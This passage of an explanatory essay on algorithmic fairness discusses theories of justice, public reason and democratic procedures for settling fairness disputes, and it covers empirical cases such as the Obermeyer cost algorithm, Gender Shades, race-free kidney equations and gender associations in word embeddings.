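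| View of justice | 97% in M, 100% elsewhere | 89% in M, 100% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Strong egalitarian: inequality is always wrong | Wrong to use | Wrong to use |
| Moderate egalitarian: inequality always counts against an action, but benefits can outweigh it | Partly wrong, even if justified overall | Partly wrong at least |
| Prioritarian: benefits to the worst-off matter most | Gap may be justified, because M gains | Unjust, because M loses |
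| Sufficientarian: everyone should have enough | No injustice, because 97% is enough | Unjust, because care for M falls below an acceptable standard |
| Classical liberal: people should have freedom and a basic safety net | No injustice | Unjust, because M gets less than a decent minimum |
| Libertarian: only force, theft or deception makes a distribution unjust | No injustice | Unjust, because patients expect the standard of care and don't get it |

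Muralidharan and colleagues treat 90% as the standard of care, the level a doctor must reach to avoid negligence, so the libertarian can describe the 89% algorithm as a kind of deception. Even a utilitarian can object, because the hospital could help M without making anyone worse off by keeping graders for M and using the algorithm for everyone else. Since all these views condemn using the 89% algorithm on everybody, a critic may call it biased. The critic may not call the 97% algorithm biased, because several reasonable views find nothing wrong with it.

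This result is sensible for the 97% algorithm, which finds more cases than the graders do in both groups. Banning it to prevent a 3-point gap would leave more members of M with undetected disease. But the utilitarian's remedy for the 89% algorithm leaves a 10-point gap, with M at 90% and everyone else at 100%. That is more than three times the 3-point gap that nobody may call biased. So the test protects people from falling below a minimum but does little about inequality above it.

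The minimum also depends on current practice. If graders caught only 85% of cases, the 89% algorithm would meet the standard of care. If hospitals everywhere began catching 97%, an algorithm that caught 95% in M might count as biased, even though it would be much better than today's graders.

### What libertarians can condemn

Treating libertarianism as reasonable might seem to excuse almost anything. For example, a libertarian may see no injustice when a bank's algorithm refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white one with the same risk profile, because the bank has used no force or deception.

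Muralidharan and colleagues reply that libertarianism, as they define it, covers only when force is justified and leaves open whether other conduct is wrong. Anyone who thinks discrimination is permissible has to show that it doesn't harm or disrespect its victims, or that such harm and disrespect aren't wrong, and either would be hard to show. Other libertarians think discrimination is wrong but that the law shouldn't forbid it. They can still support social pressure on the bank, such as an accusation of bias.

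This reply defends the accusation better than it defends anti-discrimination law. A statute is also a demand backed by power, and these libertarians reject it. Muralidharan and colleagues answer that libertarians haven't explained why fraud justifies legal force and discrimination doesn't. If no good explanation exists, this form of libertarianism isn't reasonable and can't block the law. That may be right, but the case for the law then depends on winning an argument that political philosophers haven't settled.

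Libertarians are sometimes less permissive than others. Many regard taxation for welfare as theft, so if a government used an algorithm to distribute welfare money, they would have to condemn any inequality that resulted. The critic would then need to satisfy the sufficientarian or the classical liberal, who might accept the inequality if everyone had enough.

### Contributing to an injustice

Someone can agree that a disparity is unjust and still deny that everyone who adds to it acts wrongly. Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of Taylor Swift, who benefits from prejudice in favor of white, straight, conventionally good-looking people. Her ticket sales increase the resulting inequality, but it seems implausible that she should stop selling tickets. Legislators who mandated segregated housing did act wrongly, but people who later sold their homes at prices distorted by segregation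 probably didn't.

They apply this to a more realistic version of the hospital example. Members of M make up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of the patients whom graders refer to specialists. Workplace discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure gig work, so they can't afford time off for screening, and past injustice has left them less informed about preventive care. The 97% algorithm would reduce their share of referrals to 7.1%.

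To see why, suppose 1,000 people with the disease attend screening, 73 of them from M. Graders refer about 66 members of M and 834 other people, while the algorithm refers about 71 members of M and 927 others. More members of M get help, but their share of referrals falls because referrals for everyone else rise by a slightly larger proportion. Even if the algorithm caught every case in M, their share would only return to 7.3%. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from low attendance, which supports the claim that a doctor using a diagnostic tool may not be responsible for correcting it. It also suggests that a hospital wanting to help M should start by making it easier to attend.

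Muralidharan and colleagues end with a definition. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
- using it violates distributive justice by the most permissive reasonable standard;
- no one can reasonably deny that the violation involves the algorithm's users neglecting their responsibilities.

The condition about accuracy brings back the dispute over fairness measures, because someone has to decide which comparison of accuracy counts before applying the definition. The invented bank's scores match the true chances of repayment in both groups, so they seem equally accurate, but its yes-or-no predictions are right for 84% of the majority and only 72% of group B.

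### Does this favor the status quo?

Muralidharan and colleagues accept that when reasonable moral theories conflict, the least demanding one prevails. This favors current practice, because critics of an algorithm must satisfy libertarians, while the people who run it don't have to satisfy egalitarians.

But the people who run an algorithm may be exercising power too, a point that also counted against the relativist's case for inaction. A court uses force when it jails people partly because of a risk score, so even before anyone objects, it needs a justification that nobody can reasonably reject.

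The requirement may also fail its own test. Under it, activists and ethics committees must withhold some accusations that they believe are true. An egalitarian might reasonably think that people who suffer an injustice may demand its removal even if not everyone could be brought to agree. If that view is reasonable, then by the requirement's own standard nobody may impose it on that egalitarian. Muralidharan and colleagues exempt scholarly argument, so they can still argue for the requirement, but only as advice that activists may decline.

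Even so, the test would allow many corrections. A critic could object to the 89% algorithm and to direct discrimination. They could also object to hiring tests that exclude more members of one group without measuring ability to do the job, because even libertarians can complain that such tests waste shareholders' money. The harms that the test would not allow anyone to correct are mostly gaps above a decent minimum and gaps that began with someone else's injustice, though these could add up to a lot for group M.

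### Public reason for decision-makers

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) applies a similar requirement to the people who run algorithms. Public reason is the idea that rules should rest on principles that all reasonable citizens can share. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. If the bank's answer only has to meet the bank's own standards, accountability is a formality. If it has to meet the applicant's standards, anyone with unusual beliefs can object to a responsible system. Binns proposes that the bank should have to defend its data, error rates and cut-off by standards that both could reasonably accept.

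The same rule limits complaints about corrections. Suppose landlords have long favored tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes this preference from the data it uses to train a scoring model. Some of those tenants will now find it harder to get a home. They can't reasonably complain, because others couldn't accept their religion as a reason to give them priority. So a correction can be justifiable to people even if it makes them worse off.

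Public reason also covers disputes about evidence. Being a woman correlates with responsible driving but doesn't cause it. An insurer that sets prices by sex might have to explain why a correlation justifies charging men more.

Binns suggests that shared principles might include equality of opportunity and a just distribution of income and wealth. Nearly everyone can endorse those words, but egalitarians, sufficientarians and libertarians mean different things by a just distribution. The principles are therefore either too vague to settle the case or too specific for everyone to share. Binns calls public reason only a partial answer and expects citizens to work out its content by reasoning together as equals.

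Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, worries about what those citizens already believe, and calls for auditing the implicit moral assumptions of the societies that build and use algorithms. If nearly everyone in a town assumed that members of M were careless about their health, they would see no need to remedy low attendance. Binns can reply that public reason concerns what reasonable people could accept, not what people do accept. But actual people have to judge what is reasonable, and they may share the prejudice.

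### Wong's case for a fair procedure

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong looks for a fair procedure for settling such disputes rather than expecting shared principles to settle them. Since the main fairness measures conflict, choosing one favors some people over others. Judges want to know that the people a tool flags will probably reoffend, while defendants want protection from false positives. Other members of the public may be harmed if a fairer tool leads courts to release more people who commit violent crimes. Researchers who choose a measure and optimize for it make a political decision on behalf of all these people. Wong argues that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it.

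Existing law doesn't remove the need for this choice. Algorithms can find new patterns and treat people differently based on them, including patterns unrelated to race or sex, and legislatures are slow to respond.

Wong recommends "accountability for reasonableness", a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health plans and public authorities that can't pay for every useful treatment. People won't agree on which treatments to leave out, but a fair process can give a patient some reason to accept a refusal. The process must meet four conditions. The county from the previous section could apply them when choosing between option one, with the smaller calibration gap, and option two, with the smaller gap in false positives.

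- Publicity: the county publishes its choice and its reasons. Wong adds that people must be able to read, in plain language, how the tool will affect each group. Otherwise its use is illegitimate.
- Relevance: the county gives reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant if they were looking for terms everyone could accept. It can check this by including defendants, victims and others whom the tool affects.
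- Revision and appeals: people can challenge the choice, and the county reconsiders it when new evidence or a better tool appears.
- Regulation: a public body makes sure that the other conditions are met, including by private companies.

Northpointe met part of the publicity condition when it defended its choice of measure, though only after ProPublica had criticized COMPAS.

The relevance condition is the weakest, because Daniels and Sabin don't define "fair-minded". Wong considers replacing it with the philosopher Gabriele Badano's condition that decision-makers must look for reasons every reasonable person could accept. Since any choice will disappoint someone, this means picking the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. The county then couldn't dismiss a vulnerable defendant's complaint by saying the tool makes the courts more efficient overall.

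An opinion poll can't replace this procedure because it doesn't require people to exchange reasons. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people recruited online to vote on which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use. Wong thinks this falls short because the voters didn't have to explain themselves to anyone or respond to people whom the algorithm would harm. A vote does have the advantage of producing an answer, whereas a county could meet all four conditions and still face two groups with good reasons and opposite preferences.

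### How large a gap is acceptable?

In 2016, Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose which neighborhoods would get free same-day delivery. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) cites an investigation that found the service reached white residents at more than double the rate for Black residents. This was probably because the data reflected segregation, unequal incomes and different shopping habits, all of which have historical causes. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates those inequalities.

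It is less clear what Amazon should have done. Equal coverage might require the company to deliver at a loss to make up for injustices that began centuries before it existed. Doing nothing would make those injustices slightly worse. A scholar can construct a fairness measure to support almost any position in between. Narayanan concludes that democratic politics should decide how large a gap is acceptable, and by this he means public debate in general, not only elections. He thinks scholars should try to change public opinion rather than supply a formula for companies to follow.

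Amazon's map would probably not count as biased under the public justification test, because free same-day delivery isn't part of a decent minimum and Amazon didn't force or deceive anyone. Narayanan would let campaigners demand wider coverage and win if they persuaded enough people. For Muralidharan and colleagues, winning a majority wouldn't be enough, because the people who still objected might be reasonable.

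Part of Narayanan's argument is strategic. Redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States, so people will resist a correction that redistributes if they discover that experts presented it as a technical fix. This is a good reason to be open about values, but it doesn't show that the public is right to tolerate the gap, since an unpopular policy can still be just.

Developers can also make political choices without anyone noticing. According to Narayanan, algorithms that allocate donated organs have prioritized getting the most benefit from each transplant over other values, such as whether some patients deserve an organ more. This was a large change in medical ethics, made with little public debate.

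Asking the public to rank values in advance may not help. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people discover how much they value freedom or security by choosing between specific policies. A county would therefore learn more by showing residents what options one and two would do than by asking whether they prefer calibration or equal error rates.

In one such study, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Their answers implied that detention is justified only for someone with an extremely high risk of committing a serious crime, and no existing risk tool can identify such people. The survey lacks the exchange of reasons that Wong wants, but respondents had to imagine being the person in jail, which they don't do in an ordinary poll on crime.

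### Can a democratic procedure protect minorities?

Suppose the hospital can either raise detection in M from 97% to 100% or shorten everyone's wait for an appointment by two days, but not both. M is a minority, so a vote might well favor shorter waits. Badano's condition supports the better choice, raising detection, because a person who could go blind from an undetected disease has a much stronger complaint than a person who waits two more days, however many people are waiting.

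The risk tool is a harder case because a defendant who would be jailed wrongly and a person who would become the victim of a released defendant both have serious complaints. Wong admits that the condition doesn't rank competing claims. It stops a majority from outvoting a minority over something trivial, but it may not help when both sides could lose a great deal.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, also think majority voting isn't enough. They use the political theorist Iris Marion Young's distinction between domination and oppression. People are dominated when others set the conditions of their lives and they have no say in return. They are oppressed when institutions stop them from developing their abilities or expressing their experience where others will listen. An elected government that orders a fraud-detection system may avoid dominating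 its citizens, but the system can still oppress a group whose views were given no weight. So Wielinga and Buijsman want such groups to have explicit representation, and officials to listen seriously to their representatives.

On this view, people should have a voice even if it doesn't improve the results. Some evidence suggests that they value it for its own sake. In a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, explaining how an allocation algorithm worked didn't make people think it was fairer. Letting them discuss and change the allocation did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge another possible explanation, that people tried the alternatives and found none better. People can also feel fairly treated when they aren't, and a company could hold hearings just to make a bad system easier to accept.

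Representation gives a minority influence but doesn't guarantee that the minority will win. If officials listen carefully to members of M and then choose shorter waits, the procedure has worked as designed. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable believes there is some limit on what a fair procedure may decide.

### Who takes part?

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratizing AI": wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of its profits and wider control over how it is governed. The paper gives governance priority because the public might decide to restrict access to a system.

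Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes broader public participation in governing AI, partly because it duplicates the role of elected legislatures, which already regulate companies. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. A law that requires watermarks on AI-generated text, for instance, doesn't settle whether a company may replace its translators.

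Himmelreich's objection about the burden of participation is more troubling. Participation takes time, money and connections, and the people most harmed by an algorithm often have the least of these. Members of M who can't take a morning off for an eye test are unlikely to join a hospital committee. The committee may then hear mainly from people with secure jobs, and its decision will look more legitimate than it is.

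Including members of a mistreated group can create a different injustice. An institution may keep asking them to explain their situation and then use what it learns mainly for its own benefit. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants, letting them choose which issues to discuss, and recording what they say so that anyone can check whether it made a difference. They would also give people control over whether and how to use a system before asking them to help design it, since design takes more work. When people can't participate, for example because they are too ill, officials must find other ways to learn what they need.

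These measures would help, but they leave open who is entitled to take part. Wong doesn't settle whether non-citizens should have a say, although a county's risk tool can put them in jail. Wong also worries that deliberation may exclude people who don't express their views as arguments. One possible remedy, taken from Young, is to include personal stories and other ways of speaking.

Software might make it easier to include more people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but it does not yet report that they work reliably in general use. It also warns that AI can persuade people on a large scale and make their preferences more alike, which would be a serious defect in a process meant to bring out disagreement.

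Even a well-run discussion takes place among people with unequal power. Henry Farrell complains in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a summary of a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han, that many people in AI want democracy without the politics. A county choosing a risk tool would hear from police unions, victims' groups and candidates for office, and some of them would care more about winning than about finding terms that everyone could accept. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, concede that democratization may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it too early. That seems right, because otherwise the choice usually falls to a vendor or a few officials, who have their own interests.

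### A minimum and a procedure

The two approaches can be combined. Public justification can set a minimum that no majority may breach, and a democratic procedure can decide what happens above it. The hospital may not use the 89% algorithm on members of M even if most patients vote for it. Patients, staff and the public, with members of M well represented, decide whether to spend money on closing the 3-point gap left by the 97% algorithm.

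Muralidharan and colleagues might object if a legislature forced every hospital to close that gap, since some people could reasonably reject the demand. But they allow an organization to hold its own algorithm to a higher standard, so a hospital could adopt Wong's procedure voluntarily and act on the result. Either way, the hospital has to know how many cases the algorithm misses in each group. A referral list won't show this, because it doesn't include the patients the algorithm missed.

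## Can a harm be measured before fairness is defined?

Counting the cases an algorithm misses in each group requires no theory of fairness. But to call those missed cases a harm, someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise, which interest suffered, which groups to compare, and whether the numbers measure the right thing.

### Harm and its baseline

Most writing on harmful algorithms never defines harm, as Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*. Writers who do define it usually follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to an interest. People have an interest in anything whose condition makes them better or worse off, such as their health. An activity harms them if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

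Diberardino and colleagues distinguish harm in this sense, which implies no blame, from a wrong, which is unjust treatment. A company that has good reason to lay off a worker harms the worker without wronging them. A hiring algorithm that rejects a woman because of her sex wrongs her, even if she would have turned the job down for a better offer. So in principle we can measure a harm first and argue afterwards about whether it was unfair.

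The words "without it" don't specify the alternative. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to its sickest patients and its algorithm overlooks one of them. That patient is no worse off than if there were no program, but worse off than with a better algorithm, which would have given them a place. The retinopathy example used a third baseline, the accuracy of human graders. Feinberg's definition also misses some complaints. When a biased algorithm replaces a more biased loan officer, applicants end up better off, so the comparison shows no harm, but they could still reasonably object to the algorithm.

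One way to choose a baseline is to ask what would have happened if the system had done what its owner says it does. People who disagree about fairness can all use this baseline, but they can't use it to detect anything wrong with the owner's aim.

### Whether the numbers measure the right thing

An aim such as "find the sickest patients" depends on a quality that nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such a quality a construct, and argue that many harms come from a mismatch between a construct and the data used to measure it. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system, for example, measured monthly income by adding up the wages a claimant received in a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and the system cut their benefit. We can see that the system got their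 income wrong without first defining fairness.

Jacobs and Wallach borrow two kinds of test from the social sciences, for reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the score was measuring something else. A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to. Researchers can check, for instance, whether it covers the whole concept, agrees with other good measures and predicts what it should.

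Most of these checks are factual, but one, "consequential validity", is openly moral. It involves judging what using the measure does to the world and whether we want to live in that world. Jacobs and Wallach also think that fairness itself is an "essentially contested" construct, and that disputes over its formulas are really disputes about values. But a measure can fail the factual checks before anyone considers the moral one.

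### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known failure of this kind involved software that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

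The algorithm did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than White patients with the same scores.

The cause was that the developers wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs but trained the model to predict medical spending. It predicted spending well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they had less access to care and received different treatment from doctors. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how sick Black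 patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
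| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The study's better-known figure, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance, so it is a better guide to the size of the problem than to the effect of a correction.

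The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to test a new model that predicted a combined index of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. However, Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

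The usual measures of fairness don't explain why people objected. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the hospital automatically identified, so the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. Under demographic parity, this gap favors Black patients. The scores were calibrated for cost but not for illness, so someone who thinks only calibration matters must first decide what the score is supposed to measure.

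The developers had already decided that the algorithm should identify health needs. It failed at that, and I know of no theory of fairness under which a program for the sickest patients should give priority to healthier ones.

Even a company that cared only about saving money had a reason to change the algorithm. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, and the model trained on avoidable costs identified more of those costs and selected more Black patients than the original did.

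### Misclassified faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into "lighter" and "darker".

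| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy was 88% to 94%, which hid how badly the software did on darker-skinned women. Photo quality doesn't fully explain the gap. Among the South African members, whose photographs were consistent, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

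These errors violate several fairness measures at once, because both the error rates and the reliability of a label differ widely between groups. The error rates and group sizes imply that IBM's "male" label was right for about 75% of the darker faces that received it and 95% of the lighter ones. Women made up 46% of the darker group and 43% of the lighter one, so the base rates were too close for the impossibility theorem to justify these gaps.

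The vendors soon showed that most of these errors were avoidable. Hedden's coin example therefore offers little defense, because it shows only that unequal error rates can be fair when one group's outcomes are harder to predict. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the software and found that the three companies' overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. For darker-skinned women, they fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, although the companies that weren't named may have differed in other ways.

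A libertarian might deny that the original errors were unjust, particularly at Face++, whose terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. That would be a reason not to force the company to act, but it wouldn't justify keeping the errors, since the product was sold to classify faces and was failing to do so.

Large gaps persist in some systems that do a related task, matching a photograph to a person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated an algorithm that British police use to search custody photographs. At one lower setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Police were using an old version, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes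 large improvements in the vendor's later versions. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* states that the government has bought a replacement that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

### Race in kidney function estimates

Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. A widely used equation from 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159.

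This mattered for transplants because patients in the United States who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 (in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size). A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the race term got 20.9 and had to wait until the estimate without the term fell to about 17.3. If that estimate was falling by 2 a year, the race term delayed eligibility by about 16 months.

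In 2021 a task force of US kidney specialists recommended a new equation that estimates kidney function without using race. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared estimates with measured kidney function. The table gives the median errors.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
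| 2009, race term removed | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, developed without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, so it fell somewhat short of its own aim. But the new one underestimates it by about as much, and is less accurate for everyone else. The difference between the groups' errors grows from about 3 points to 7.5. Someone who cares only about calibration could therefore defend the race term, but nobody could defend the cost algorithm on the basis of its stated aim.

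The case for the change also depends on the judgment that doctors shouldn't use race, a social category that covers people with very different ancestry and bodies, to adjust an individual's result. Another judgment is that the direction of an error matters, because overestimating kidney function can delay specialist care and a transplant, and Black Americans already have high rates of kidney failure. Similar concerns led an American Thoracic Society panel to reject the use of race in lung testing in 2023, as *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes.

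Underestimating kidney function also does harm. A doctor may prescribe too low a dose of a cancer drug, withhold a useful medicine or turn away a healthy kidney donor. And if other patients' estimates are too high, their referrals may come late. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues more generally that removing race from risk assessments would harm patients of all races, because they and their doctors would make decisions with less accurate information. It quotes guidance by Obermeyer and colleagues that supports part of this argument. They write that race may help an algorithm predict the right target, but that an algorithm with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs.

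A better test eases the conflict. Inker and colleagues found that, among equations that omit race, those combining creatinine with cystatin C, a protein in the blood, were more accurate and had smaller differences between groups. People on both sides have reason to prefer these equations where the cystatin C test is available.

From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to identify Black candidates on the kidney waiting list whom the race term had delayed and to credit them with the lost time. By March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,000 candidates had received credit, averaging about two years. Kidneys are scarce, so moving these candidates up moved others down. This harmed some of the others, in Feinberg's sense, by making them wait longer. More accurate measurements of kidney function can't settle whether it also wronged them, since that depends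 on whether they were entitled to places they held partly because the old equation had delayed someone else.

### Is choosing the aim already a value judgment?

A critic can reply that the first two cases look uncontroversial only because someone had already made the controversial choices. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) argues that ethical concerns apply to the problem a model addresses as well as to its results. An employer who wants "good workers" has to define that as something a model can predict, and some definitions will exclude more members of a given group than others.

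The cost algorithm partly supports the critic's view. Avoidable cost and chronic illness are both defensible targets, but selecting patients by them produces groups that are 21.0% and 26.7% Black, respectively. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), which reuses the hospital data, examines how to weigh errors on one target against errors on another when the correct target is in doubt. Illness isn't quite the right target either, because the program should ideally choose the patients whom extra care would help most, and they may not be the sickest. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that better labels can't completely solve this kind of problem, because even accurate records of what happened to patients don't show what would have happened under different conditions.

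But uncertainty about the best target doesn't justify using a bad one. Total cost was a worse target than avoidable cost for finding preventable emergencies, and a worse target than chronic illness for finding sick people. A hospital could reject it for either purpose without deciding which purpose mattered more.

The choice of groups can also be disputed. Buolamwini and Gebru used the labels "male" and "female" because the software did, and they acknowledged that this leaves out transgender identities. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) reports research finding that commercial services performed worse on transgender people and couldn't classify non-binary people at all. Judging the software by its own aim doesn't reveal this last problem, since the aim was to sort everyone into two categories. Some people will conclude that companies shouldn't sell such software, however accurate it is.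 Still, adding groups to an audit can reveal further failures without removing the errors already found for darker-skinned women.

The critic has a stronger case on thresholds. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces persuaded officials to reverse a measure that reduced bias in their searches, because it produced fewer potential suspects. A looser threshold gives detectives more leads but exposes more innocent people to suspicion. Testing can show how many false matches each threshold produces in each group, but someone has to decide how many are acceptable in return for a lead.

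Charley Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, describes a more sweeping version of the reply from the communications scholar Mike Ananny, who holds that people make algorithmic errors rather than discover them. Ananny served on a university task force that examined software for detecting cheating in online exams. The software made more errors for dark-skinned students. The fault could lie in its data, in the assumption that every student has a quiet room, in teachers who trusted its warnings, or in a university that relied on large classes and little staff time. Where people locate the fault affects who they think should fix it. But the task force could confirm the difference in error rates before its members agreed on any of this, and a student wrongly suspected of cheating is worse off whichever account is right.

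The philosopher Youjin Kong raises a different doubt in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (2025), which discusses an insurance model that wrongly treats drivers of red cars as riskier. Fixing the model makes business sense, but Kong thinks it has little to do with fairness, which requires challenging the structures that keep some groups below others. On this view, people agree about the hospital algorithm only insofar as they treat it as a faulty product. That may be true of some of them. But the fault arose because Black patients received less care, and correcting it would direct more care to them, so people have reason to support the correction whether they see a technical error or an injustice.

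The critic is right that a system's stated aim can't be the final standard. A vendor could escape the charge of failure by relabeling its health score as a cost score. Obermeyer wants developers to be required to use such accurate labels, so that a hospital looking for sick patients would know not to buy a cost score. People can also object to an aim that a system achieves, as the invented bank's critics do.

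## Which associations in language and image models are clearly harmful?

The hospital algorithm had one stated aim, so even people who disagreed about fairness could see that it was failing. A language model has no single aim, since people use it to translate letters, screen job applicants and write stories. An association that helps with one task can do harm in another, so anyone who wants to correct the model has to decide which associations are wrong in which uses.

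### How a model associates words

Older language software shows the process most simply. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector or word embedding. A program reads a huge collection of text and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Nurse" ends up close to "doctor" because both words often appear near "hospital" and "patient". Nobody tells the program what any word means. (Chatbots also turn words into vectors, but they adjust each vector to fit the surrounding text.)

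A typical vector contains about 300 numbers. Suppose there were only two, one that tracks gender and one that tracks royalty:

man = (−1, 0), woman = (1, 0), king = (−1, 3), queen = (1, 3)

To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", the program starts with king, subtracts man and adds woman:

(−1, 3) − (−1, 0) + (1, 0) = (1, 3)

The result is the vector for "queen". In real vectors, no single number represents gender, and the program returns the word whose vector is closest to the result.

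In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word vectors trained on Google News articles to complete analogies. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ...", the answer was "homemaker".

Analogy tests can exaggerate bias. The word closest to the result is often the starting word, so the usual procedure excludes it. In the famous example, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", a program that follows this procedure can't answer "computer programmer", however neutral its vectors are. *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) cites Nissim and colleagues, who think that analogy tests can suggest biases the evidence doesn't support and also conceal real ones.

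Better evidence comes from where occupations lie between "she" and "he". Nurse, receptionist and librarian were among the closest to "she", and captain, philosopher and architect were among the closest to "he". These positions roughly matched the stereotypes US crowd workers reported, with a correlation of 0.51.

### Facts and prejudices in the same vectors

Some of these associations reflect facts. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) studied word vectors trained on 840 billion words and other tokens from the web. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people pair words faster when they find the ideas similar. They measured how close the vectors were instead of how fast people responded.

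Each word's score is its average similarity to one set of words minus its average similarity to another. For example, if "rose" has an average similarity of 0.30 to pleasant words and 0.10 to unpleasant ones, it scores 0.20. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of two groups of words, divided by the spread of all the scores. By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
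|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because one describes people and the other describes words. But the vectors reproduced every human association the researchers tested.

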